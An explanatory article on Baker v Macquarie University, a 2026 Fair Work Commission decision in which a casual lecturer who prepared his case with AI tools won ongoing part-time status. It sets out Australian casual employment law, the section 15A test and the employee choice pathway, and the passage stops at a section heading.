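# Baker v Macquarie University: the casual academic who used AI to win an Australian employment case

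## What happened in Baker v Macquarie University?

*Gregory Baker v Macquarie University* [2026] FWC 3054 is a decision of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, about when a casual worker can claim a permanent job. Baker had taught computing at the university, in Sydney, on casual terms since 2023. On 12 August 2026 Commissioner Stephen Crawford found that Baker did not meet the legal definition of a casual employee, and ruled that the university should treat him as an ongoing part-time employee.

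Baker had relied on the employee choice pathway, which lets a casual notify the employer that the job is no longer casual and seek permanent status. The pathway was part of the changes to casual employment that Australia's Labor government passed in 2024, and it took effect on 26 August that year. The Commission did not rule on it until almost two years later. Baker ran the case without a lawyer and prepared it with paid AI tools, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

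Press reports described the case as a first for both the law and the technology. The legal first is well supported. Crawford observed that the Commission had not considered such a dispute before, according to McNamara (2026), in *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission*, and LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, also describes it as the first case on the pathway. The technological first is harder to establish. The Australian Financial Review, the business newspaper that broke the story, called the win the "first known successful use of technology by a self-represented person" in the law, as quoted in Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, told the same newspaper that it was the first publicised court victory by an AI agent, meaning a generative AI system set up to carry out a task of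 several steps. Both descriptions are limited to known or publicised cases, so they would miss anyone who won a claim prepared with a chatbot and never spoke to a journalist. Paterson's description also doesn't quite fit the case, because the Commission is not a court and the winner was Baker rather than an AI agent.

### From the first notice to the decision

Baker told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that he began teaching in Macquarie's School of Computing in 2023 and taught the same subject each semester. Crawford described Baker's contract as a "reasonably standard casual contract", and it did not guarantee regular work. The idea of changing his status came up in October 2025, while he was using ChatGPT for career planning. ChatGPT suggested moving to a part-time role, which would allow him to apply for research grants, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Academic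 credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*.

Baker gave the university his notification, the written notice that starts the pathway, on 5 November 2025. That date comes from FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant to deal with a dispute* (2026), a summary of the decision on a commercial website that tracks workplace rulings. The Act's casual employment provisions, reproduced in the Fair Work Commission's *Fair Work Act 2009* (2025), give an employer 21 days to answer a notification in writing and require it to state its grounds if it refuses. The university's reply was therefore due by 26 November. It did not accept the notification. Meetings and correspondence did not settle the dispute, and Baker applied to the Commission in December 2025.

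The parties still could not agree after the case reached the Commission, so it went to arbitration, where the Commission hears both sides and makes a binding decision. The hearing was on 12 May 2026. The university filed a late submission on the eve of the hearing, and Baker used his AI tools to prepare a reply. Crawford gave his decision on 12 August, a little over nine months after the notification.

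FairWorkMate reports that the Commission had to judge Baker's status as it stood on the day of the November notification and disregard anything that happened afterwards, including changes to teaching arrangements in the second semester of 2026. This means an employer cannot defeat a notification by rearranging the work during the dispute, and an employee cannot improve the case by picking up more regular hours.

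Baker had "no formal legal training" (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026, *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*), but he did have a professional background in computing and in applying AI. Leigh Howard, an experienced employment barrister, appeared for the university, as did a lawyer from the Australian Higher Education Industrial Association, which represents universities as employers. The Lawyer Mag reported that the university was considering an appeal after the decision. An appeal from a single commissioner goes to a Full Bench of at least three Commission members.

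### What a casual gains and gives up

Australian employment law distinguishes casual employees from permanent ones, who may be full-time or part-time. Permanent employees can usually expect regular weekly hours, get paid leave, and must give or receive notice before the job ends. Casual employees go without most of this in exchange for higher hourly pay. They receive a casual loading, which is a percentage added to the ordinary rate, although some have a specific casual rate instead.

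The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Casual employees* uses a loading of 25 per cent in its worked example. (The Ombudsman is a government body, separate from the Commission, that gives workers and employers information and help.) With that loading, a job that pays a permanent employee $40 an hour pays a casual $50. In the example, Josh is a bartender at a pop-up restaurant that has opened for the summer. Each week he sees the shifts on offer for the following week and chooses which to accept. The shifts vary, and the owner does not know whether the restaurant will still be operating in autumn.

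The exchange makes sense to both sides for work of that kind. It can make less sense after three years in the same job, because the missing entitlements do not build up with time. Casuals get no notice of termination, no redundancy pay and few kinds of paid leave, in the Ombudsman's words "even if they work regularly for a long time". (Long service leave is an exception in some states and territories.) A casual lecturer who falls ill mid-semester gets no paid sick leave, and one whose subject is offered to somebody else the next year gets no redundancy pay.

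Workers who convert to permanent status lose the loading they were paid for being casual. Some people prefer the higher rate, which is one reason to leave the choice with the employee. The Ombudsman also stresses that a regular pattern of work does not by itself make someone permanent. The legal test is whether the employment relationship includes a firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work, and Baker had to show that his did, whatever the label on his contract.

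### The National Employment Standards and enterprise agreements

Two layers of rules governed Baker's job, and the university's case depended on how they fit together. The lower layer is the National Employment Standards, the minimum rights in the Fair Work Act 2009, Australia's main federal employment statute. Casuals get fewer of these rights than permanent staff. Theirs include two days of unpaid carer's leave and two days of unpaid compassionate leave on each occasion, ten days of paid family and domestic violence leave a year, and unpaid community service leave. A casual who has worked regularly for at least 12 months and reasonably expects to continue may also ask for flexible working arrangements and take unpaid parental leave. Access to the employee choice pathway is also one of these minimum rights.

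The Standards sit below the enterprise agreement, a collective agreement that sets pay and conditions at one employer or a group of employers and that the Commission must approve. Deputy President Easton approved the university's academic staff agreement (Macquarie University, 2023) on 17 October 2023, about ten months before the pathway took effect.

The university argued that this agreement requires its continuing academics to do research, so a person who only teaches could not become one, as Future Campus' *Teaching-Only Staff On Cards* (2026) reported in the week of the ruling. Crawford held that the National Employment Standards prevailed over the agreement. In *Enterprise agreement classifications cannot constrain NES rights, Fair Work Commission confirms*, the law firm Lander & Rogers considered this the more significant part of the case for employers and thought the use of AI had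 drawn attention away from it. A builders' association in Canberra also warned its members about the ruling, in Master Builders ACT's *When casual becomes permanent*, which noted that the 2024 changes had worried industries with seasonal or term-based rosters.

### How the Commission differs from a court

A person without a lawyer has a better chance of managing a case in the Commission than in most courts, because the Act keeps the procedure informal. Under section 591, the rules of evidence and procedure do not bind the Commission. Section 590 lets it choose how to inform itself. According to Fair Work Commission guidance, it can require people to attend, call for written and oral submissions or copies of documents, take evidence under oath, carry out its own research, and hold either a conference or a hearing. An applicant can submit emails and teaching schedules without first learning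 the technical rules on what a court would admit. But under the same guidance, the rules of evidence remain relevant, and members cannot ignore them where doing so would cause unfairness between the parties.

Lawyers do not appear as of right. Section 596 says that a party may use a lawyer or a paid agent (someone who represents people for a fee but need not be a lawyer) only with the Commission's permission, subject to some exceptions. The Commission may grant permission on any of three grounds:

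- a representative would enable it to deal with the matter more efficiently, taking into account how complex the matter is;
- the party cannot represent itself effectively, so that refusal would be unfair;
- refusal would be unfair having regard to fairness between that party and the others in the case.

Even if a party meets one of these grounds, the Commission must still decide whether to use its discretion in the party's favour. AREEA, an employer association for the resources and energy industry, points out that, according to the explanatory memorandum to the 2008 bill that became the Act, people were generally expected to represent themselves. The Commission's draft fact sheet, *Representation by a paid agent* (2026), similarly answers "No" to the question of whether a person needs a representative, and warns that those who have already hired one may still have to speak for themselves.

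None of this guarantees that the two sides will be evenly represented. In the Fair Work Commission's *Joseph Osure v Zoe Honner, Kent Hua, National Disability Insurance Agency* (2025), a worker was appealing against the dismissal of a bullying claim and objected when the agency asked to use a solicitor. His partner, who had no legal training, represented him. The Full Bench allowed the solicitor because the notice of appeal ran to 32 pages and 13 grounds, the evidence was substantial, and the solicitor already knew the material from the earlier hearing. The three members accepted that the two representatives differed in knowledge and expertise, but reasoned that a responsible lawyer gives both sides some help by bringing out the relevant issues, and that they could keep the hearing fair themselves.

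Under section 596, a party needs no permission to be represented by a lawyer who is its own employee, or who works for an employer organisation that is representing it. The university's lawyer from the Australian Higher Education Industrial Association would fall within that exception, but Howard, its outside barrister, would ordinarily have needed permission to appear. The case involved an untested provision and an argument about how an enterprise agreement interacts with the Act, which would seem to support granting permission on the efficiency ground.

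Costs are the other large difference. In Australian courts, the losing side commonly has to pay much of the winner's legal bill. Before the Commission, under section 611(1) of the Act, each party generally bears its own costs. The Fair Work Commission (2025) restated this rule in an unfair dismissal matter where one side sought $43,972.26 from an applicant who, it alleged, had repeatedly failed to attend hearings. According to Fair Work Commission guidance, however, a member may order costs against a person who brought or resisted an application vexatiously or without reasonable cause, or who should have seen that it had no reasonable prospect of success.

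Under this rule, Baker could take on a university represented by a barrister at relatively little financial risk, provided his case was reasonable, because he would not ordinarily have had to pay the university's legal costs if he lost. But if he had hired a lawyer, he would ordinarily have had to pay that lawyer himself even if he won, and the teaching job at stake was part-time.

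## When is a worker a casual under Australian law, and how can a casual become permanent?

The Fair Work Act excluded casual employees from paid annual leave from the start, but for its first twelve years it did not define them. Courts had to define the term, and they gave conflicting answers in two cases about workers at the labour-hire company WorkPac. In 2021 Parliament defined a casual based on the job offer. In 2024 it replaced that definition with one that depends on how the relationship works in practice, and Baker relied on the 2024 definition.

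### The pattern of work or the contract

In *WorkPac v Skene* (2018), WorkPac described an employee as a casual although he worked a regular roster set a year in advance, according to LSJ's *Another casual conundrum*. WorkPac argued that a casual was anyone whom the relevant award or enterprise agreement called one. (An award sets minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation.) Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this. They reasoned that, on WorkPac's reading, someone could work nine to five, Monday to Friday, for years without earning paid leave, because an agreement called them a casual. An employer and as few as two employees can make such an agreement.

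The judges did not accept that Skene's claim to leave failed because casuals receive a loading instead. They thought Parliament wanted employees to take time off and rest, since the Act restricts how much leave they can exchange for money. An award or agreement that allows the exchange must leave the employee with at least four weeks of leave. The judges were also not persuaded by the complaint that Skene would be paid twice, through both the loading and the leave. The Act does not require an employer to pay a loading to someone who is not a casual, and it was not clear that Skene's flat rate, at first $50 an hour and later $55, included one.

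The court therefore gave "casual employee" its meaning from earlier cases, which was someone without a firm advance commitment about how long the job will last or which days or hours they will work. Irregular and unpredictable work is the usual sign that there is no such commitment. But the pattern of work was only evidence, and the judges accepted that a true casual's work might turn out to be regular. To decide whether a commitment existed, they looked at how both sides had behaved and at the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship. They found that Skene was not a casual and that WorkPac owed him annual leave.

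Within seven weeks of that judgment, another WorkPac employee, Robert Rossato, relied on it to claim leave and public holiday pay. He had worked at two Glencore coal mines in Queensland from July 2014 until he retired in April 2018, under six successive contracts. Towards the end of each year, Glencore issued rosters for the whole of the following year. Rossato worked seven days on and seven off much of the time, and neither company asked whether he intended to come in on a rostered day. The Federal Court agreed in May 2020 that he was not a casual.

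In *WorkPac Pty Ltd v Rossato* (2021), the High Court of Australia reached the opposite conclusion. Six judges, writing jointly, held that a firm advance commitment had to be an enforceable term of the contract. They relied partly on the wording of the Act, which referred in several places to long-term casuals with a reasonable expectation of continuing, regular work. Since a casual could have that expectation, it could not be what made someone permanent. The judges also thought that a court's job was to enforce legal obligations, and that anything short of a binding promise was not a commitment in any legal sense.

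Rossato's contracts contained no such promise. They described the work as "assignment-by-assignment", left WorkPac free not to offer another assignment, and let either side end a casual assignment on an hour's notice. The rosters showed when he was likely to work but did not entitle him to the shifts. The court held that the judges in Skene had been wrong to look beyond the written terms where the parties had followed those terms.

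Calling a worker "casual" in the contract still did not settle the matter, as WorkPac itself accepted, and the court left open the possibility that conduct could vary the contract. Rossato's lawyers had expressly declined to argue that the contracts were a sham. But years of regular work would no longer help an employee whose written contract promised nothing beyond the current assignment.

Before the High Court ruled, Parliament passed the *Fair Work Amendment (Supporting Australia’s Jobs and Economic Recovery) Act 2021*, which contained the first version of section 15A, the statutory definition of a casual employee. Under it, a person was a casual if the employer offered the job on the basis that it made "no firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work according to an agreed pattern", and the person accepted on that basis. The phrase came from the Skene judgment, but the test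 now depended on what the parties had agreed at the time of the offer. To prevent double payment, the Act also required courts to deduct any identifiable casual loading from compensation for a worker wrongly treated as a casual.

A new Labor government reversed direction. It introduced a large "Closing Loopholes" bill in September 2023, passed part of it that year and moved the rest to a second bill, according to employment law scholar Andrew Stewart's *Supplement for Stewart's Guide to Employment Law* (2025). The second bill became the Fair Work Legislation Amendment (Closing Loopholes No 2) Act 2024, whose changes to casual employment took effect on 26 August 2024. A similar change to the line between employees and independent contractors took effect at the same time. The High Court had held in two 2022 cases that the contract was decisive on that question too, and Parliament again directed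 decision-makers to look at how the relationship works in practice.

### The present test in section 15A

The rewritten section 15A, which the Fair Work Commission applied in Baker's case, starts with a general rule. An employee is a casual only if two things are true:

- the employment relationship lacks a firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work;
- the employee is entitled to a casual loading or a specific casual rate under the contract, or would be entitled to one as a casual under an award, enterprise agreement or similar instrument.

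Paying the loading is therefore necessary for an employee to be a casual, but it is not sufficient, because there may still be a commitment to ongoing work.

Most of the section explains how to look for that commitment. The decision-maker has to assess the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship, wording from the Skene judgment that the High Court had criticised. A commitment can be a term of the contract. It can also be a mutual understanding or expectation that falls short of a term, which the High Court had said was not enough. Because it must be mutual, an employee's private hope of more work does not qualify. However, the employer need not have stated the commitment in writing or aloud, because the Commission can infer an understanding from what the two sides did after signing the contract and from how they carried it out.

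The section then lists four considerations that may point to a commitment:

- Whether the employer is unable to choose whether to offer work, or the employee is unable to choose whether to accept it, and whether this is so in practice. A contract may say that a worker can refuse shifts when nobody could realistically do so.
- Whether the employer is reasonably likely, given the nature of its enterprise, to have continuing work in future of the kind the employee usually does.
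- Whether full-time or part-time employees do the same kind of work in the employer's enterprise.
- Whether the employee has a regular pattern of work. The pattern can be regular without being uniform. It can vary over time, and reasonable absences for illness, injury or recreation do not break it.

The Commission must consider all four, but no single one is decisive and an employee does not need to satisfy them all. The Commission can also consider other facts.

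The summer bartender in the Ombudsman's example is plainly a casual under this test. Rossato's job would have been harder to classify. WorkPac could have relied on his right to turn down an assignment and on the hour's notice. But he could have pointed to year-long rosters, and to more than three years in which everyone assumed he would turn up, as evidence of a mutual expectation. The presence of permanent staff beside him would have been weaker evidence, because they worked for Glencore and the section concerns the employer's own enterprise.

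Under section 15A(5), someone who starts as a casual remains one, even if the facts of the job change, until one of four things happens: the employee changes status through the pathway, the Commission orders a change, the employee converts under an award or enterprise agreement, or the employee accepts the employer's offer of non-casual work and starts it. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Casual employment changes* describes the definition as a test of the position when a person starts the job. This gives employers some of the certainty they had wanted after Skene, because they do not owe backdated leave when a job that began as casual gradually becomes regular. The rule protects them only if the job met the definition of casual at the start.

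The Act's amendment history shows no change to section 15A or the pathway between the 2024 reform and 28 March 2026, so the same provisions were in force when Baker applied to the Fair Work Commission and shortly before his hearing. Another amending Act, published on the Federal Register of Legislation as the *Workplace Relations Legislation Amendment (Building Cooperative Workplaces No. 1) Act 2026* (2026), took effect in July 2026, five weeks before the decision, but it has no part on casual employment. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms* (2026) also mentions no change to the definition or the pathway in its summary.

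### Academics on fixed-term contracts

Universities have a special rule. Under section 15A(4), an employee is not a casual, whatever the general test would say, if four conditions are met:

- the contract includes a term under which it ends after an identifiable period, even if either side can end it sooner;
- the employee belongs to the academic or teaching staff of a higher education institution;
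- one of the two national higher education awards covers the employee;
- the employee is not a state public sector employee, as the Act defines that term for certain states.

An award can cover someone for this purpose even when a university's enterprise agreement applies to the job instead, so an agreement does not take a lecturer outside the rule. Most other industries have no equivalent rule. For example, whether a shop assistant on a six-month contract is a casual depends on the ordinary test.

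The rule prevents a university from treating a lecturer on a fixed-term contract as a casual merely because it has made no promise beyond the end date. But only a casual can use the employee choice pathway, so a lecturer who is not a casual because of the rule cannot use it to seek an ongoing job. For the purposes of the pathway, section 66A excludes employment for a specified period, task or season from the meaning of full-time and part-time employment, so a university that accepts a notification cannot satisfy it with a one-semester contract.

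### The old conversion system

The 2021 Act also gave casuals a route to permanent work, called casual conversion. Employers had to assess eligible casuals and offer permanent employment to those who met the criteria. Casuals could also request conversion. According to The Conversation, the employee must have worked for the employer for 12 months, with a regular pattern of hours for six months, and be able to continue that pattern as a full-time or part-time employee. An employer could decline if conversion was likely to require significant changes.

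The Conversation reported in 2021 that universities had offered permanent status to fewer than 1 in 100 casual staff since the system began in March that year. The figure covers only the first months, and it counts offers, so the proportion who became permanent may have been lower. It is also a share of all casual staff, including many who had not worked long enough to qualify and some who would not have wanted a permanent job, such as retired professors and working professionals who teach an occasional class.

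Even so, the same article estimated that between 48,000 and 110,000 people worked as casual academics in 2019. The range is wide because universities reported full-time equivalents rather than headcounts. The lower figure assumes three people for each full-time equivalent position, and the higher assumes seven. Measured in full-time equivalents, casuals did 31 per cent of university teaching. By the article's conservative estimate, about a fifth of casual academics either pieced together work at several institutions or held a doctorate and hoped for an academic career. The existing arrangements were most likely to disadvantage these people.

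The contributors doubted that a wish for cheap labour fully explained the low rate. University teaching runs in blocks of 13 or 16 weeks, which made it hard to show six months of regular hours, and enrolments were difficult to predict after the fall in international students. Universities also feared that conversion would become a "backdoor" into jobs they normally filled by open competition. Some enterprise agreements had contained conversion clauses for twenty years without reducing the number of casuals. A number of these clauses required selection on merit or evidence of academic potential.

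A casual who disagreed with a refusal had limited recourse, as the Fair Work Commission's decision in *Sachi Udadewa Arachchige Dona Sachithra Thathsarani Udadewa Arachchi v Adecco Industrial* [2025] FWC 72 shows. Arachchi had worked as a business analyst at BlueScope Steel since June 2023 through the labour-hire agency Adecco, averaging 20 and later 30 hours a week. In September 2024 Adecco told her that she did not qualify for conversion, saying that her hours had not been regular for six months or could not continue without significant changes. She asked for a review the next day. In November, before she had a formal answer, Adecco made her redundant, and she applied to the Commission twelve days later.

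The new law had started, but transitional rules kept the old conversion system in place for another six months for existing casuals at larger employers, so Deputy President Anderson applied the old section 66M. That section allowed the Commission to mediate, conciliate or make a recommendation, but the Commission could arbitrate only if both parties agreed. Adecco did not agree, and the section let any employer avoid arbitration this way, even one that was sure it would lose.

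Anderson dismissed Arachchi's case because she was no longer an employee when she applied, not because of the consent rule. He observed that the result would have been the same under the new section, so casuals under either system need to apply while they still have the job. He also said that an order about employment status could apply only to the future, and that the Commission could not award the compensation she wanted or recreate a job that had ended. Arachchi had a practical reason to continue, since a permanent employee would have had greater rights on redundancy.

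| | Casual conversion (from 2021) | Employee choice pathway (from 26 August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The employer, by assessing the casual and making an offer | The employee, by giving a notification |
| Service needed | 12 months | 6 months, or 12 at a small business |
| Main question | Has the casual worked a regular pattern that could continue in a permanent job? | Does the relationship still meet the definition in section 15A? |
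| Arbitration | Only if both sides agree | Available without the employer's agreement |

The new test helps some casuals more than others. Six months of steady hours met an important part of the old test, but a steady pattern is now only one consideration among several. Someone who teaches every semester but not between semesters has a better argument than before, because the pattern of work can fluctuate and other evidence counts.

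### The employee choice pathway, step by step

Division 4A of Part 2-2 of the Act contains the pathway to permanent employment. The Division's stated object is a framework that is "quick, flexible and informal". The version current in August 2025, which the Fair Work Commission reproduces on its website, sets out the following steps.

1. The employee must have worked for the employer for at least six months, or at least 12 if it is a small business (in general, one with fewer than 15 employees). An employee cannot start while a dispute about the pathway is under way, or within six months of an earlier refusal or the resolution of an earlier dispute.

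2. The employee gives the employer a written notification under section 66AAB. To do this, the employee must believe that the job no longer meets the definition of casual employment, judged on the current relationship. Belief is enough at this stage, and the section does not require the employee to attach evidence.

3. The employer consults the employee and replies in writing within 21 days. If it accepts, it must state whether the job will be full-time or part-time, what the hours will be and when the change starts, after discussing these points with the employee. The change normally takes effect from the first full pay period after the reply.

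4. If the employer refuses, it must give reasons and rely on at least one of three grounds in section 66AAC. It can say that the employee is still a casual under section 15A. It can say that there are fair and reasonable operational grounds for refusing. Or it can say that acceptance would breach a recruitment or selection process required by or under federal, state or territory law, such as the rules for merit-based hiring in the public service.

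5. The two sides try to settle any dispute through discussions at the workplace.

6. If that fails, either of them can refer the dispute to the Commission under section 66M. The Commission must first try something other than arbitration, such as mediation or conciliation, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

7. The Commission can then arbitrate under section 66MA. It may order that the employee remain a casual, or that the employer treat the employee as full-time or part-time from the first full pay period after the order or from a later date. It can also make other orders it considers appropriate.

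The operational grounds in the fourth step give employers the most room for argument. The Act's examples are substantial changes to the way the employer organises work, significant effects on how the enterprise operates, and substantial changes to the employee's conditions that would be reasonably necessary to comply with an award or enterprise agreement. A change can be substantial if it would significantly affect how the employee has to work. The recruitment ground is narrower and does not fully address the old worry that conversion could be a backdoor into academic jobs. On the wording of the section, a university whose own policy prefers open competition would not meet this ground unless some law required that process.

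Any order the Commission makes at the last step must be fair and reasonable, and it cannot be inconsistent with the Act or with a term of an enterprise agreement that applies to the parties. Macquarie relied on this restriction. The Commission must also consider whether the employee's conditions would have to change substantially to comply with the agreement. Anyone who breaches an order can face a civil penalty.

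Section 66L prohibits an employer from cutting a casual's hours, changing their pattern of work or ending their job to avoid the pathway. Giving a notification is also a "workplace right", so an employer that punishes an employee for it may breach the Act's separate rules against adverse action. An employer cannot use the pathway to force a casual to become permanent. It also does not have to offer more hours to someone who converts, so a lecturer who teaches a few hours a week can become permanent without becoming full-time.

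## Why did the Commission find that Baker was not a casual?

Commissioner Crawford found that Baker did not meet the definition of a casual employee when he gave the university his notification on 5 November 2025. To succeed, Baker had to persuade Crawford that the relationship included a firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work, even though his contract did not contain one. He did not have to dispute his casual rate of pay.

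### What each side could argue

According to McNamara, Baker argued that his relationship with the university rested on a commitment to continuing work as a lecturer in a computing subject. He asked the Commission to infer a mutual expectation of further work from the parties' conduct. He had taught regular, scheduled hours in consecutive semesters from 2023 to 2025, and the university had engaged him again each time.

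Baker seems to have confined his argument to one unit, according to Genevieve Grant's *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case*. He may have taught others, since Future Campus refers to computing subjects in the plural. The narrow focus helped him because much of the legal test concerns the kind of work the employee usually does. If he had relied on several subjects, the university could have asked whether each would run again and whether he would teach it.

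The university's best evidence was its standard casual contract with Baker, which did not guarantee regular work. Under the High Court's 2021 ruling in Rossato, that would probably have decided the case in the university's favour. Since 2024 the contract has been only part of the evidence, but a written term promising no further work still gives the Commission some reason to doubt that both sides expected the work to continue.

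The university could also accept that Baker's work was regular and still maintain that he was a casual. Regular work does not by itself rule out casual employment, as the law firm Carroll & O'Dea notes in *What Employers need to know about Closing Loopholes (Part 2)*. Published accounts give much more detail about the university's other argument, that its enterprise agreement ruled out a teaching-only continuing job, than about its argument on whether he was a casual.

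### Whether either side could refuse the work

On the first of the four considerations in section 15A, Crawford found "a degree of inability" on both sides, meaning the university could not freely withhold the work and Baker could not freely refuse it.

Crawford's reason was that Baker had a "critical role" lecturing in a core subject of the School of Computing, and students would face significant disruption if their lecturer could decide from week to week whether to turn up. The university had little more freedom than Baker did, since it could not sensibly withhold the sixth week's lecture just to avoid paying for it. Crawford added that the university depended on Baker's regular, scheduled work more than an employer normally depends on a casual's. Replacing a lecturer halfway through a subject is harder than finding another bartender the same afternoon when a casual turns down a Friday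 shift.

This evidence is strong for the semester itself but weak for the time between semesters, because once the exams were over, the university could give the subject to another lecturer and Baker could take a different job. Crawford acknowledged that the parties could revisit their arrangements after each semester, and said this "reduces the weight that should be afforded to this matter".

McNamara quotes that remark straight after mentioning the regular pattern of work, but does not say which factor Crawford meant. The remark makes most sense as a comment on the parties' inability to refuse work, because neither is bound for long if both can reconsider every few months. That freedom does less to show that the pattern was irregular, since the parties could agree to the same hours every semester. It could still make the pattern weaker evidence of a commitment, so Crawford may have meant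 the pattern instead. On either reading, he counted the factor in Baker's favour but gave it less weight than he would have if the arrangement had run without a break.

### Whether the work would continue

Crawford found that the work was likely to continue. The university needed the teaching that Baker did "on an ongoing basis".

The evidence for this was good and did not depend on anything Baker and the university had said to each other. A university needs someone to lecture in the core subjects of its computing degrees for as long as it offers those degrees. Baker would have had a much weaker case after teaching an optional subject with a small enrolment or covering for a colleague on leave.

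However, the university could agree that it would need a lecturer in the subject every year while maintaining that it had not decided on Baker. A large supermarket, for example, will always need checkout staff, but this does not make each of them permanent. Baker needed to connect the continuing work to himself, and the most obvious connection was that the university had chosen him every time.

### Whether permanent staff did the same kind of work

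McNamara reports that the university's employment of full-time and part-time staff also counted in Baker's favour. The inference is that if an employer's permanent employees do a certain kind of work, that work does not require casual staff.

The university had a reasonable reply here. Lander & Rogers observe that in some institutions casuals do most of the teaching-only work, while ongoing academics are also expected to do research and administration. If "work" means the whole job, a permanent lecturer at such a university does not do the same work as a casual who only teaches.

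But the section refers to the same *kind* of work, and a permanent academic who lectures in computing does that kind of work for part of the week. Future Campus cites a study by Gwilym Croucher and Liz Baré of the University of Melbourne, which estimates that casuals do 27 per cent of information technology teaching in a sample of Australian universities. Other staff do the rest, although some of them may be on fixed-term contracts, and the figure is not specific to Macquarie.

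Nearly every university department has permanent staff who teach, so this consideration would favour almost any casual lecturer who brought a claim like Baker's.

### Whether the pattern was regular

Baker had taught the same subject each semester since 2023, according to Information Age, and Crawford treated his pattern of work as regular despite the gaps between semesters. The Act does not require a uniform pattern, and teaching that stops and restarts with the academic calendar is predictable.

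In an earlier case under the previous rules, a longer regular pattern of work than Baker's was not enough. Toby Priest had taught at Flinders University in Adelaide for 11 straight semesters. The Commission accepted that he met the test on hours but ruled that Flinders did not have to offer him a continuing job, as reported in Campus Morning Mail's *Another way towards regular jobs for uni casuals*. Priest claimed under the casual conversion system, which had its own criteria and grounds for refusal, so Crawford's ruling does not contradict that decision. Baker did not need as long a record because he could combine his with evidence about the students, the core subject and the permanent staff.

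Taking these matters together, Crawford concluded that the relationship was "not characterised by an absence of a firm advance commitment", a double negative that comes from the definition. He could reach this conclusion from how Baker and the university had worked together over three years, without finding a meeting or an email in which the university committed itself to Baker.

### Why later changes did not count

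Section 66MA(5)(b) of the Act required Crawford to decide whether Baker's work was continuing without considering the changed teaching arrangements in Semester 2 of 2026, which FairWorkMate mentions.

Under that provision, the Commission must ignore "conduct of the employer and employee" after the notification, both when it considers whether to make an order and when it sets the terms. This is consistent with the rest of the pathway, where the employee gives a notification based on the current employment relationship and the employer must respond on the same basis. If the Commission instead looked at the relationship on the day of the hearing, it would be deciding a different question from the one the employer answered. The difference could be large at a university, because a whole semester can pass before the hearing.

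The Act already prohibits an employer from changing a casual's hours or pattern of work to avoid the pathway. But an employee who relies on that prohibition has to address the employer's purpose, and a university can have many honest reasons for changing a timetable. Under section 66MA(5)(b), Crawford did not need to decide why the arrangements had changed. He disregarded the change, but that does not imply that the university had acted improperly.

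The rule probably hurt the university more than Baker. A real change of arrangements between semesters would have been the clearest proof that the university was free to revisit them. Without that proof, Crawford had to weigh the university's freedom against its record of engaging Baker again every time. But the rule could also work against Baker, because Information Age reports that the university had scheduled him to teach the subject again in 2026. If it scheduled him after 5 November 2025, he could not rely on that fact.

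The provision covers only what the employer and employee do. A sudden fall in enrolments or a change in government funding would not obviously be the conduct of either, although a university's decision to cancel classes in response would be. A later case may have to decide how far the Commission can consider the outside event while ignoring the university's response to it.

### Can recurring fixed terms amount to indefinite work?

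Crawford thought Baker's work had less in common with true casual work than with "recurring fixed-term periods" of part-time work. He therefore thought the casual label was wrong, but his description also gives the university its strongest argument.

If Baker worked in a series of fixed periods, the university can argue that it was committed to him only until the end of each semester. Six such commitments do not amount to a commitment to indefinite work. Crawford's own observation that the parties could revisit the arrangements after each semester supports this. So does section 66A(2), which excludes employment for a specified period from the pathway's definition of part-time employment. Crawford was therefore comparing Baker's job to a form of employment that no one can get through the pathway.

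The answer available in the decision depends on the word "recurring". Crawford compared Baker's employment with separate fixed-term jobs but did not find that it consisted of them, and he found that the university needed the teaching on an ongoing basis. Under the definition, a commitment can be a shared expectation. If the university and Baker both expected in November 2025 that he would keep teaching the subject, with no end date in mind, their expectation was indefinite even though they settled the details one semester at a time.

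Indefinite employment can still end. A permanent employee can resign, and an employer can make them redundant when it no longer needs the work. The university's ability to end the arrangement therefore does not prove that the arrangement had an end date. It is more damaging to Baker that the university could end it simply by not engaging him again, without the notice a permanent employee would receive. But the university could do this because it treated him as a casual, and whether he was one was the question in dispute.

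An older case gives some support for combining the two ideas. According to *When is a casual employee really a casual*, a summary on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the Federal Court accepted in Rossato's case in 2020 that there could be a commitment to continuing and indefinite work "even if only on a fixed term". The decision is weak authority now, because the High Court overturned it the following year and Parliament did not include those words when it restored the practical test in 2024. But it does show that experienced judges had not regarded a fixed term and a continuing commitment as incompatible.

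Taken too far, the university's argument would also trigger the special rule that an academic whose contract has an end date is not a casual. The National Tertiary Education Union (NTEU), which represents university staff, reads the rule broadly. Its *New laws governing casual work* states that a university must hire an academic on a fixed-term or continuing basis to teach for one semester.

The history of the 2024 law gives that reading some support. Labor and the Greens reportedly negotiated an amendment the evening before the bill passed the House of Representatives on 29 November 2023. Times Higher Education's *Seasonal employment ruling could slash Australian casualisation* described the amendment as a ban on the casual employment of staff who work semester to semester, and reported that universities would not be able to treat a semester as a "season". *Anticipation and angst as Australia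 changes casualisation laws*, a later article in the same publication, said that, as a result, administrators who wanted to be sure of a teacher for the whole semester could not rely on insecurely employed staff.

If the university says it was committed to Baker until the end of each semester, it describes something close to fixed-term employment, which is not casual. It could instead say it had no commitment even during the semester, but then it has to explain how either side could have ended the arrangement in the sixth week, and Crawford found that in practice they largely could not.

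Still, the special rule is not enough to show that Baker was not a casual. It applies only where the contract has an end date, and the findings that McNamara and Future Campus quote rest on the general test. Lecturers covered by the special rule also cannot use the pathway. While the bill was before Parliament, the first Times Higher Education article warned that the changes might limit fixed-term staff's entitlements to permanent work.

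The weakest step in the reasoning is therefore the inference from the university's need for a lecturer to its commitment to Baker. The quoted findings are mostly about how important the teaching was and how disruptive an interruption would have been. They establish that Baker's work during a semester was not casual in any ordinary sense. For the period after the semester, they rely on the university continuing to need the work and continuing to give it to him. Three years of that is reasonable evidence of a shared expectation, particularly in a core subject, but another Commission member could accept the same facts and decide that the university had made no commitment beyond each semester. The inference would be much harder to establish for a lecturer who had taught for only two semesters or had moved between subjects as vacancies arose.

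## Why did the university's enterprise agreement not prevent the change, and what was ordered?

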